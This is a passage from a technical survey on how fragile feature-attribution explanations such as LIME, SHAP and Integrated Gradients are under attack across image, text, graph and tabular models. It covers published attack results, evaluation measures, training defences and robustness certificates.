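LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial rows, many of which look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest to recognise such rows and built it into a model. The model uses only race or gender when a row looks real, and a harmless column when it looks artificial. The explanations therefore mostly reflect the harmless behaviour.

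When the attack used one harmless column, LIME ranked that column first for every test record in COMPAS and in a dataset on crime in US communities, and for 91% of the records in German credit data. The attack on SHAP displaced the sensitive column from first place for 84% of COMPAS records, 100% of the communities and 85% of the German applicants. But the models built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as the original biased model for only 91% of COMPAS records, 75% of the communities and 80% of the German applicants. Where the decisions differed, the deceptive model had not used the sensitive column as intended, so some of SHAP's new explanations may have been right.

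Lin and colleagues explain in general terms why this works. Two models can agree on every realistic row and still get different explanations, because the explainer also runs them on unrealistic rows. If the explainer filled in missing columns only with values that fit the known ones, the two models would get the same attribution scores.

Changing the reference data can also change the scores. For the applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 9, income had a score of 1 when the reference applicant's income was 40. If the lender instead chooses a reference applicant with an income of 55, both applicants get approved, so there is no difference to explain and income's score falls to 0.

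*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on audits. An auditor asks a company for samples of records from two groups, to measure how much of the gap in their outcomes comes from a sensitive column, such as gender. The company samples one group honestly. For the other, it favours records that make the sensitive column look unimportant, but keeps the distribution of model outputs close to the true one so that statistical tests don't detect the selection.

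Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks and tree models. The median reduction in the sensitive column's score was about 90% on the COMPAS and bank marketing data and about 50% on the Adult and crime data. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection of reference rows. An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek used a genetic algorithm to alter the reference rows themselves. Laberge and colleagues found that their tests systematically detected this attack, partly because it does not account for the relations between columns.

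The success rates of these attacks measure how easily a system's owner can mislead an auditor, not what an applicant could achieve by changing one entry.

Retraining a model can reorder its important features even without an attacker. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained a model with a different random seed. The cause is correlated columns, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next on the second. These SHAP rankings cover the whole model rather than one prediction, but the result is still a reason to keep the trained model fixed when testing an edit.

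### The missing test for categories

None of these studies searches for the valid category changes that most alter the explanation while preserving the prediction.

| Study | Changes categories | Keeps records valid | Requires the same class | Searches for the worst explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, forests | No | No explicit rules | No | Yes |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, COMPAS | Yes | Yes, uses real records | No | Only among test records |
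| Vascotto and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Itzhakev and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for known relations | No, changes it | No |

The rating for Vascotto and colleagues is "partly" because copying a category from a real record ensures that the value is permitted, but the resulting combination of values may still be impossible. Itzhakev and colleagues handle combinations by training regression models to update dependent columns, such as a clinical score based on other measurements, after each change.

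Research on attacks against summaries of a whole model is also scarce. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports very few studies of such attacks on tabular data, and its own attack modifies the model.

The missing test would take little computing time for tree models. The scores are constant within each cell of the grid, so a researcher needs to try only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. An ensemble of 100 trees with six levels of questions has at most 63 thresholds per tree, or 6,300 in total, so there are at most that many ways to change one numerical entry. Trying them all would take about a minute per applicant at a hundredth of a second per explanation. Changing two entries would allow up to about 20 million combinations, which would take a little over two days to try.

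For categorical columns, the researcher would try each permitted category and recalculate any columns that depend on the edited one. Trying every allowed edit to one or two entries would find the true worst case, which the greedy searches used on text can miss.

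## Are these explanations more or less fragile than those of image models?

Published results can't settle whether these explanations are more or less fragile than those of image models, because studies of different data types use different edit budgets, measures and search methods. Attackers have changed image explanations almost completely with edits too small to see, while word swaps are visible. But even randomly chosen edits to a few words or graph edges can change an explanation considerably.

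### The first image attack

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier from 2016, so their figures are now mainly history. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and let every pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Starting from the original image *x*<sub>0</sub>, the attack repeats this step 300 times, with α = 0.5:

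$$x_{p+1}=x_p+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x_0,x_p)\big)$$

*D* measures how much the explanation has changed, and the attack clips any pixel value that exceeds the limit. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the scores' centre of gravity, an idea that ExplainFooler later applied to sentences. A third shifts the scores towards a chosen region, and in one photograph it moved them from a truck to a cloud above it. The attack returns whichever of the 300 images changes the explanation most while still getting the original label.

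Each step of the attack needs the gradient of an explanation that is itself based on gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes such second-order gradients as requiring a lot of computation. They are also zero in a network made of linear pieces, like SqueezeNet, so the attack computes its steps on a smooth approximation and tests the result on the real network.

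Even random noise of ±8 per pixel left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in place for all three explainers tested. Two unrelated lists of 1,000 would share about 2%, since a typical ImageNet input has 50,176 pixels. The attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation much further than noise did, but Ghorbani and colleagues show these averages only in plots, without exact values. Integrated Gradients was the hardest explainer to attack. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to bends in the decision boundary, because a small step near a bend can change the gradient's direction.

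Later work measured the effect of the same kind of attack. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives one example, a photograph of a windflower, in which only one of the top 1,000 pixels in the Integrated Gradients explanation stayed in the top 1,000. The Kendall correlation was 0.26, so about 63% of all pairs of pixels were still in the same order. For networks with ordinary training, *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reports an average overlap of 39% and a Kendall correlation of 0.46 on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and 54% and 0.68 on road signs.

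These overlaps probably exaggerate the change. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal et al., 2023) points out that top-*k* overlap treats a shift of one pixel as a complete loss, which can make random noise look as strong as an attack. When the paper also counted an original top pixel as kept if a new top pixel was right next to it, the overlap on Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits rose from about 40% to over 90%. However, this correction is too generous for such small images. The paper compares the top 100 of 784 pixels, and two random lists of that size would overlap by about 70% under the looser rule, compared with 13% under the strict one.

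### Newer image results

*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks two larger ImageNet classifiers in a single step without using the network's gradients directly. The attack finds the class the network ranks second for an image, takes a typical picture of that class, and faintly blends that picture's most important pixels into the original. The paper measures the total change in pixel scores as a percentage of the original total. If the scores moved entirely to different pixels and their total stayed the same, the change would be 200%.

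An attack that blended a fifth of the positively scored pixels at 6% changed explanations of a vision transformer by 129%, compared with 69% for random noise. For ResNet-18, an older design, the changes were 67% and 58%. With the faintest blending of the fewest pixels, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations more than the attack did (15% compared with 12%). The attack also altered the images slightly more than the noise did, which may explain part of its larger effect. These figures are for a version of SHAP adapted to neural networks.

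The attack on CLIP in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* changes an image so that the map of important regions highlights something else, for example something other than the bench in a photograph that CLIP still labels "bench". On ImageNet, the number of top regions shared by the old and new maps, divided by the number in at least one of them, was 0.45 to 0.55. That is equivalent to a top-*k* overlap of 62 to 71%, compared with 84 to 93% on Flickr30k, another set of photographs. CLIP's maps divide an image into just 49 regions, so shifts within a region don't count as changes.

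### The four data types side by side

The table's image results come from Pesce and colleagues, its text results from Sinha and colleagues' tests of Integrated Gradients, its graph results from Li and colleagues' tests on molecules, and its tabular result from Vascotto and colleagues. "Chosen edits" are those picked to change the explanation. The last row divides the change from random edits by the change from chosen edits.

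| | Images | Text | Graphs | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | One pixel value, by 1/255 | One character or word | One edge | One category, or one step in a number |
| Usual budget | Every pixel, by up to 8/255 | 10% of the words | 2 edges in a molecule, 10 in a large network | Up to 0.1 in each numerical column |
| Who can notice | Almost nobody | An attentive reader | Someone who knows the original connections | Someone who knows the true record |
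| Search method | Gradient steps, or one-step blending | Trying replacements word by word | Gradients to find candidates, then trying combinations | Mostly random changes |
| Measure | Total change in scores | Rank correlation | Explanatory edges lost | Rank correlation |
| Result of chosen edits | 129% (transformer), 67% (ResNet-18) | 0.64 to 0.81 | 65 to 70% | No figure with the class held fixed |
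| Result of random edits | 69%, 58% | 0.71 to 0.86 | 26 to 45% | Below 0.8 for 20 to 30% of census records |
| Random as a share of chosen | 53%, 87% | 53 to 94% | 37 to 69% | Unknown |

### Why the raw numbers cannot be ranked

Attack budgets for images and text are in different units, and a brightness change of 8/255 can't be converted into a number of words. An image attacker can change every pixel, while a text attacker with a 10% budget can change only one word in ten, which makes image explanations look more fragile. But each word change is much larger than a pixel change, and this makes text explanations look more fragile.

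The number of features affects the measures too. Keeping 30% of the top 1,000 pixels is far better than chance, whereas keeping 30% of the top half of a sentence's words would be worse than chance. Strict overlap also makes image explanations look more fragile than they are, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information and credit can move between them without changing what a viewer would conclude. In text, moving credit from "not" to the next word, "good", would change a reader's conclusion.

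A swapped word, an added edge or a new job category changes the content of the input, so some of the change in scores may be correct. This makes explainers for discrete data look worse than they are. The same is true of invisible pixel changes, though to a lesser extent. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that saliency scores correctly describe the network's sensitivity both before and after such a change, and that the network is fragile rather than the scores.

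A network can also give very different outputs for images that look alike to a person. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. They propose comparing explanations only for images to which the network gives nearly the same output. Otherwise, a test of the explainer partly measures the classifier's weakness.

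The search methods also differ. TEF chooses among whole words without using gradients, and Ivankay and colleagues left a gradient-based version for future work. A stronger search would probably find more damaging edits, so the text results may make explanations look more robust than they are. The graph results may do the same, because Li and colleagues do not allow their attack to delete explanatory edges, whereas the image and text attacks can alter the highest-scored features directly.

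The choice of network affects the result even when the data and the measure stay the same. The same attack on ImageNet photographs changed the vision transformer's explanations about twice as much as ResNet-18's. A difference of that size between one image model and one text model would therefore be weak evidence of a general difference between images and text.

### Does discreteness protect an explanation?

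There is a good argument that it does, because an image attacker can combine thousands of tiny changes that all push in the same direction. Suppose the quantity under attack depends on *d* input numbers with weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, whose squares add up to 1. If the attacker moves each number by ε in its most damaging direction, the total effect is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|\le\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

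with equality when all the weights are the same size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, leaving a typical effect of about ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so careful coordination could be up to 388 times as effective as noise. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is 55.

Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar argument about dimension, and they found explanations more robust for CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images. But they used a different network for each dataset, so image size may not be the only cause.

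An attacker who swaps words has much less to gain from searching. If the effects of 15 candidate replacements varied like independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would on average be only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The attacker also can't blend words, for example by mixing a little of "bad" into "good". Pesce and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to text and tables, but it relies on mixing 6% of one image into another.

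Ghorbani and colleagues suggest discretising images as a defence, though they did not test it. If a program rounded each brightness value to one of ten levels, an attacker's change of 8/255 would be about a third of a level. Roughly 69% of pixels would keep their level, so the attack would have no effect on them. The other 31% would move a whole level, about three times the change the attacker made.

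In text and graphs, every edit is a jump of this kind. Swapping in even one synonym can move a word's embedding a long way, and adding an edge changes the messages a node receives from all its neighbours. These jumps are the basis for arguing that discreteness does not protect explanations, and the random baselines in the table partly support that argument.

Other random edits changed explanations much less. Ten flips in the large product network changed PGExplainer's explanations only slightly, and WordNet synonyms seldom changed the highest-scoring word in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test. Explanations of image models are also sensitive to random edits, since random pixel noise pushes most of an image's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000. But Ghorbani and colleagues report that this noise leaves the overall shape of the explanation largely unchanged, while their attacks move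 it to other parts of the image.

The ranges in the last row of the table overlap, so they don't show that discreteness works mainly by making searches useless. If it did, random edits would do nearly as much damage as chosen ones in text and graphs, but much less in images. This test is weak because the table's image attack takes only one step, while Ghorbani and colleagues' 300-step attacks do far more damage than noise. The text baseline also starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, which makes random edits look more damaging.

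Whether larger inputs have more stable attributions depends on how the number of allowed edits grows with input size. A single swap changed BERT's word scores less in long film reviews than in short sentences. But when up to 10% of the words could be changed, DistilBERT's Integrated Gradients scores changed almost as much in the long reviews as in the short sentences. Image attackers have the most generous budget of this kind, because they can change every pixel in an image of any size.

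Discrete inputs seem to protect against invisible attacks, and probably limit how much an attacker gains by searching for an effective edit. Covert manipulation is therefore a greater concern for image explanations. But attribution scores for text and graphs can't be counted on to stay stable under ordinary edits either, such as small changes in wording or connections.

### Has anyone used one explainer and one measure on several data types?

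The closest study is by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who tested LIME and SHAP on handwritten digits and tables in 2018 and found instability in both. But they explained a neural network for the digits and random forests for most of the tables.

The Lipschitz ratio used by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the change in scores divided by the change in input, depends on the number of features. Moving every column by 0.1 in a table with eight columns gives a distance of 0.1 × √8 = 0.28, while doing the same to the 784 pixels of a digit image gives 2.8. The same change in scores would therefore give a ratio about ten times as high for the table. They use the values only to compare explainers, which avoids this problem.

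Two later works apply the same explainers and measure to images and text. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) tests SHAP, LIME and gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, on two image classifiers and RoBERTa. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. It scores 196 patches per image instead of individual pixels, so the number of features is much closer to that of a text.

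However, "stability" in these works means that a model given only the highest-scored features keeps its prediction as more of the input is added. An explanation can pass that test and still change completely after one word swap. A search found no study that attacks the same explainer on images, text, graphs and tables and measures the change in its scores the same way for all four.

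## When the edit is a real change of content, should the explanation have stayed the same?

The explanation should sometimes change. If a swapped word or an added edge makes the model compute the same class in a different way, a faithful explainer has to produce different scores. Readers may still have good reasons to want stable explanations, and a few tests can distinguish a faulty explainer from a real change in the model's computation.

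### The same label for different reasons

*ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether the second feature is above 3. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of that threshold go down different branches, so they need different explanations. *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. "Generally" seems too strong, because the conflict arises only where the model's decision process changes between neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME's and SHAP's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied a lot for a small neural network trained on the same kind of data.

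Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to ExplainFooler in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. Adversarial examples show that a network can treat two texts very differently even if they mean the same to a person. Requiring both texts to get the same label is a weak safeguard, since a two-class model that picked labels at random would meet that requirement half the time.

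To show the problem without relying on an explainer, Ju and colleagues built a classifier in two stages. An extractor picks about 20% of the words in a film review, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. If the extractor picks different words, the prediction rests on different evidence. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but made the words picked before and after the swap overlap as little as possible. A synonym counted as the same word as the original.

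When 10% of the words changed, the selections before and after the edit had an average overlap (F1 score) of 0.32, and 31.8% of the reviews had no selected word in common. When 20% changed, the overlap was 0.18, and 50.5% of the reviews had no selected word in common. Two random selections of four words from a 20-word sentence would have an average overlap of 0.2, so the overlap after the larger edits was about what chance would produce.

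This is good evidence that a label can stay the same even when the basis for it changes completely, but this may happen less often in ordinary classifiers than the result suggests. An extractor that has to select a few words and discard the rest may change which words it relies on more easily than a BERT classifier that reads all of them.

Yang and colleagues' leave-one-out results suggest that an ordinary BERT classifier's behavior also changes. A single synonym swap reordered the scores, and because these scores involve no sampling or approximation, BERT's actual response to losing a word must have changed.

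### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

To limit differences in confidence, Kiourti and colleagues count an input *x̃* as similar to *x* only if it belongs to the set

$$S=\big\{\tilde x:\ |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho\big\}$$

*F<sub>y</sub>* is the logit of the predicted class, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. δ limits the change in the logit, and ρ limits the change in the input. Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average L2 distance between the attributions of *x* and those of the inputs in *S*. A low OSR means the explainer is robust.

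They find such inputs with a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of a single picture, so the generator learns to make close variants of it. Extra terms in the generator's loss are meant to control the logit and preserve the class. Each picture needs its own pair of networks, which takes 46 seconds to train for a small CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

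Kiourti and colleagues compared explainers on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which uses nearby training images of the same class, ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the bad one. They conclude that OSR is better at measuring the explainer independently of the network.

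The ranking may be stable simply because OSR doesn't adjust for the size of the scores. Halving all of an explainer's scores would halve its OSR without changing the explanation. If some explainers consistently give larger scores than others, OSR could rank them in the same order on every network.

Their limit on the logit is also loose. In the published examples δ is 5, and in a two-class model, lowering one logit by 5 can reduce the predicted probability from 0.999 to 0.87. The "tedious film" edit from the first section, which cut the confidence from 0.98 to 0.57, would be within the limit, because it lowers the logit by only 3.6 if the other logit stays fixed. The printed loss formula is also nearly the reverse of the definition, since it penalises an exact copy of the picture but not an image whose logit falls by δ or more.

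The definition is still useful, and it is easier to apply to discrete inputs than to images. Attacks on text, graphs and tables already run the classifier on every candidate edit, so a researcher can discard the candidates that change the logit by more than a small amount.

A model can reach the same output in different ways, as the loan example showed. In an image example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 before a tiny change and 0.7307 after it, yet the saliency map changed markedly. The difference in confidence is too small to explain the change in the map, but a change in how the network reached its answer could explain it.

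Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore look inside the model. One of their measures divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal values:

$$RRS(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\big\rVert_p}{\max\big(\lVert (h_x-h_{x'})/h_x\rVert_p,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

Here *e* stands for the attributions, *h* for the values in a hidden layer, and ε for a small number that prevents division by zero. The maximum covers nearby inputs *x*′ with the same predicted class. A large change in the attributions counts for less if the hidden values also changed a lot. In a toy example with a two-layer network, every altered point kept its class, but the hidden values of some became more like those of the other class.

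The measure divides by each original score, so a trivial change from 0.001 to 0.011 counts 20 times as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.25. It can also make a faulty explainer look better than it is, because hidden values can change in ways that don't affect the prediction.

### Why a reader may want one explanation anyway

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discussed this objection in 2018, using the example of an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, whose influence varies from one image to the next. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, while someone trying to understand what it has learned about the world needs the features it uses consistently across similar images. They argue that for the second purpose, the explainer may need to be even more robust than the model.

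Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues on philosophical grounds that an explanation is poor evidence of a real pattern if it changes when the data change by less than the measurement error. Scientists often treat a result as real if it survives small changes in the data or the method. Hancox-Li accepts that such instability may not matter to someone who only wants to know how one model processed one input.

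The same argument applies to words. Whether a patient writes that a rash "gets worse" or "becomes worse", the complaint is the same, and a doctor would expect the same explanation for both. If the classifier treats the two wordings differently, the doctor needs to know, but the fault is in the classifier. An explanation that changed less between the wordings would be easier to understand but less accurate about the text the patient wrote.

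This reply therefore supports the conclusion that an explanation of one input is an unsafe guide to similar inputs, but not the conclusion, common in attack studies, that the explainer misrepresented the model.

Kiourti and colleagues' results suggest that greater stability can even mean lower accuracy. SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer by their measure, yet it was the worst at identifying the pixels whose removal changed the output. Integrated Gradients was less robust but better at identifying those pixels.

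### Tests in which the model cannot have changed

Burger and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on unedited texts, which is the simplest way to rule out a change in the model's reasoning. Any difference between the resulting explanations comes from LIME.

Another way is to make an edit that the model ignores by design. A bag-of-words model only registers which words a text contains, so shuffling them changes nothing. A graph network likewise gives the same output however a program numbers the nodes. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, check whether the scores move with their features:

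$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(e(gx),\ g\,e(x)\big)$$

*G* is the set of reorderings, *gx* is the reordered input and *e* gives the attributions. A value of 1 means that every word or node kept its score when it moved, and any lower value is due to an error in the explainer. The tests included a bag-of-words network for IMDb film reviews and a graph network for 433 molecules, with 50 random renumberings of each molecule.

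Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and Feature Permutation, which replaces features with values from other inputs, both failed. They use random baselines, which aren't reordered with the features. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient and perturbation methods pass on such models if the reordering leaves the baseline unchanged, for example when the baseline is all zeros. Because the failing methods' baselines are random, part of their failure would probably also appear in repeated runs on the same input.

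The test has a narrow scope. BERT uses word order, so shuffling a review would change the model's input. A useless explainer that gave every word the same score would also pass.

Similar predictions are not enough to make two inputs equivalent for this kind of test. Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied image networks in which rotating or reflecting a picture hardly changed the predictions but changed the gradients much more.

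### Which evidence separates the explainer from the model?

Some attacks avoid editing the important features. XAIFooler leaves the top-ranked words alone, and Li and colleagues forbid deleting explanatory edges, but the model's reasoning can still change under either rule. In the loan example, raising savings from 9 to 10 leaves income untouched but correctly halves income's score. The list of important features also comes from the explainer under test. If the explainer wrongly ranks a crucial word low, the attack can edit it.

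The tests of GXAttack use a generator from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) that plants shapes in a graph and provides the correct explanation for each node. That explanation consists of the planted shapes' edges within as many steps of the node as the network has layers. The generator doesn't use the trained network's weights, so the correct explanation stays the same whatever the network has learned.

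*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) uses house-shaped patterns to illustrate the problem. The house predicts the right class in nearly all cases, but so do the smaller square and triangle within it. A network may have learned to rely only on the triangle. An explainer that correctly highlighted the triangle would then score lower for leaving out the rest of the house.

Human intuition about whether an explanation should change can be just as misleading for text. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time, so a faithful explanation of many of those answers might assign little importance to the question.

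*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* assumes that small edits that preserve the prediction very likely preserve the essence of what the model does. GXAttack's edits shift the predicted probability, which is a reason to doubt this. Treating the planted shape as the correct explanation would be more convincing if researchers first showed that the network depends on that shape, both before and after the edit. They could also write a simple model by hand, so that they know the rule the model follows as well as the rule that generated the data.

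**Removing the newly important features.** Suppose a synonym swap elsewhere in a review moves the top score from "dull" to "plot". A researcher can remove each word from both versions of the review and see how far the predicted probability falls. The figures here are invented:

| Word removed | Fall in the original text | Fall in the edited text if the model changed | Fall in the edited text if the explainer is wrong |
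|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| plot | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The new explanation is right if removing "plot" now changes the prediction most, and the explainer has failed if removing "dull" still does. This comparison comes closest to showing whether the explanation should have stayed the same, but a brief search found no attack study that ran it on its own edited inputs.

The ranking of explainers can depend on how the researcher removes words. Ju and colleagues compared three explainers of a BERT sentiment classifier, and each test favoured the explainer that most resembled it. Leave-one-out came first when they deleted the highest-scored words, with an average fall in probability of 0.54 compared with 0.48 for the runner-up, Marg. Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, came first when they replaced the highest-scored words with BERT's suggestions (0.39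 compared with 0.38). HEDGE came first when they masked the low-scored words.

Deleting single words to check a leave-one-out attribution would only repeat the explainer's own calculation. Deleting one word at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If either "dull" or "plot" is enough for a negative label, deleting one has little effect, so the researcher should also delete both together.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations by whether the selected edges are necessary for the prediction and sufficient to produce it. On three datasets where the correct explanations are known, these scores correlated strongly with the explanations' accuracy. This gives some support for using edge removal to compare graph explainers on average, though it can still mislead for a single prediction.

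### What a fragility study should report

A fragility result is much easier to interpret if the study reports enough to rule out other causes of the change in scores.

| What to report | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Changes in probabilities and logits, with separate results for edits that barely move them | A change in confidence |
| Explanations from repeated runs on the unedited input | Sampling noise |
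| Results with the edited features left out of the comparison | A change confined to the edited features |
| The effect of removing the old and new top features, before and after the edit, by at least two methods | A change in the model's reasoning |
| Evidence that the model uses the planted pattern, if there is one | A wrong answer key |

Ju and colleagues also suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions and testing explainers on models trained to resist adversarial examples. GXAttack's results fit the first suggestion, since the attack did less damage to explanations of nodes predicted with at least 0.9 confidence. But those explanations were also less accurate before the attack, so they had less accuracy to lose.

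Without the removal results, a study can show that explanations differ between inputs people consider equivalent, but it can't show that the explainer is unfaithful.

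## Which defences work, and what can be guaranteed?

Training a text classifier against attacks on its explanations can make its word scores much steadier, but a stronger attack might undo the gain. For graphs, a voting method is proven to preserve part of the explanation when a limited number of edges change. Proofs exist for text too, but they don't guarantee that the word scores stay the same. Attempts to detect altered graphs failed, and hiding how the explainer works weakened the attacks without stopping them.

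### Training to protect predictions

Adversarial training alters some training inputs so that the classifier mislabels them, then trains the classifier to label them correctly. To test whether this also protects explanations, Sinha and colleagues ran ExplainFooler on an adversarially trained BERT. They trained it using the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* on 10,000 training texts each from AG News and IMDB, and on all the training texts from SST-2.

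This BERT's explanations mostly changed more than those of the ordinary models. When under 10% of words were changed, the rank correlation of its Integrated Gradients scores was 0.53 on SST-2, 0.38 on AG News and 0.45 on IMDB, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The exception was LIME on AG News, where this BERT had the highest correlation of the three models (0.70).

There was no ordinary BERT for comparison, so these results don't prove that adversarial training did any harm. They certainly don't show a benefit, although a later paper on medical texts cites them as evidence of one. A classifier that keeps its label through more word swaps gives the attacker more edited versions to choose from. This could explain part of the difference, but it can't easily explain why random picks also changed this BERT's scores more (0.73 on SST-2, compared with about 0.80 for the other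 two).

### Training to protect explanations

That later paper, *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023), reports a clearer benefit. It measures robustness with an attack, also called DARE, that works much like TEA. The main difference is that the replacement words come from a language model suited to the subject. When a word was hidden, DistilBERT, which supplies TEA's replacements, had it among its top five predictions 73% of the time in cancer research abstracts and 58% in hospital discharge summaries. PubMedBERT reached 91% on the abstracts, and Clinical-Longformer reached 87% on the discharge summaries, though it had been trained on text from the same collection.

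DARE tries five replacements per word and changes at most 5% of the words. For discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words, it tries three replacements per word and changes at most 0.5% of the words. In one drug review, changing "better or happier" to "better or anything" lowered the cosine similarity of the word scores to -0.32, while the confidence stayed at 1.0.

Ivankay and colleagues tested two defences. One was ordinary adversarial training. The other, FAR, comes from work on images and penalises changes in the explanation directly. For each text *s*, it first searches for a damaging edit:

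$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{s'\in N(s)}\big\{(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,d[A(s'),A(s)]\big\}$$

It then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the damage:

$$\min_\theta\sum_s\big\{(1-\delta)\,\ell(\tilde s)+\delta\,d[A(\tilde s),A(s)]\big\}$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, *d* is the distance between two lists of attributions, and γ and δ set how much the explanation counts. For the cancer abstracts, γ and δ were both 0.85. For the drug reviews, γ was 0, so the search looked only for edits that hurt the prediction, and the explanation counted only in the second step.

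The table gives the average cosine similarity between the word scores before and after DARE's edits. The last column gives the classifier's F1 score on unedited texts.

| Texts | Training | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Attention | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.67 | -0.09 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
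| | FAR | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| | Adversarial | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| | FAR | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

FAR improved every explainer on both datasets it was tested on. It also lowered TEA's robustness constant, the ratio of the change in scores to the change in meaning, by 38 to 76%. Accuracy fell on the cancer abstracts, a set of only 1,852 texts, but not on the 215,063 drug reviews.

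FAR's main drawback is its memory use, because it has to store several forward and backward passes at once. It processed four or eight texts at a time, compared with 128 or 64 in ordinary training. This may be why there is no FAR result for the long discharge summaries.

FAR used only Integrated Gradients during training, but explanations from the other three methods also became more stable. This is probably because the classifier itself responds more similarly to the original and edited wordings, which is desirable if they mean the same thing. But DARE's replacements don't always preserve the meaning. One of its edits against the FAR-trained model changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect. Training on such edits penalises the model for changing its explanation when it should.

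FAR training also used replacements from the same language models that DARE used in the test. An attacker with other replacements or a better search might change the attributions more, and Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that DARE gives no guaranteed lower bound on robustness.

### Three kinds of proof

A certificate would settle that doubt, since it covers every edit within its limits, including those that no attack has found. Three papers offer guarantees, but each covers something different. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies graph explanations with a method called XGNNCert. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for word scores. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) finds sets of words that are enough to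 determine a prediction.

| | What the proof guarantees | Which edits it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNNCert | The class stays the same, and so do at least λ of the *k* explanatory edges | Up to *M* added edges or deleted non-explanatory edges, with *M* calculated for each graph | Deleted explanatory edges, added nodes, changed node features |
| EnsembleSHAP | At least *r* of the changed words are among the *e* highest-scored words | Up to a set number of changed words that change the predicted class | Edits that preserve the class |
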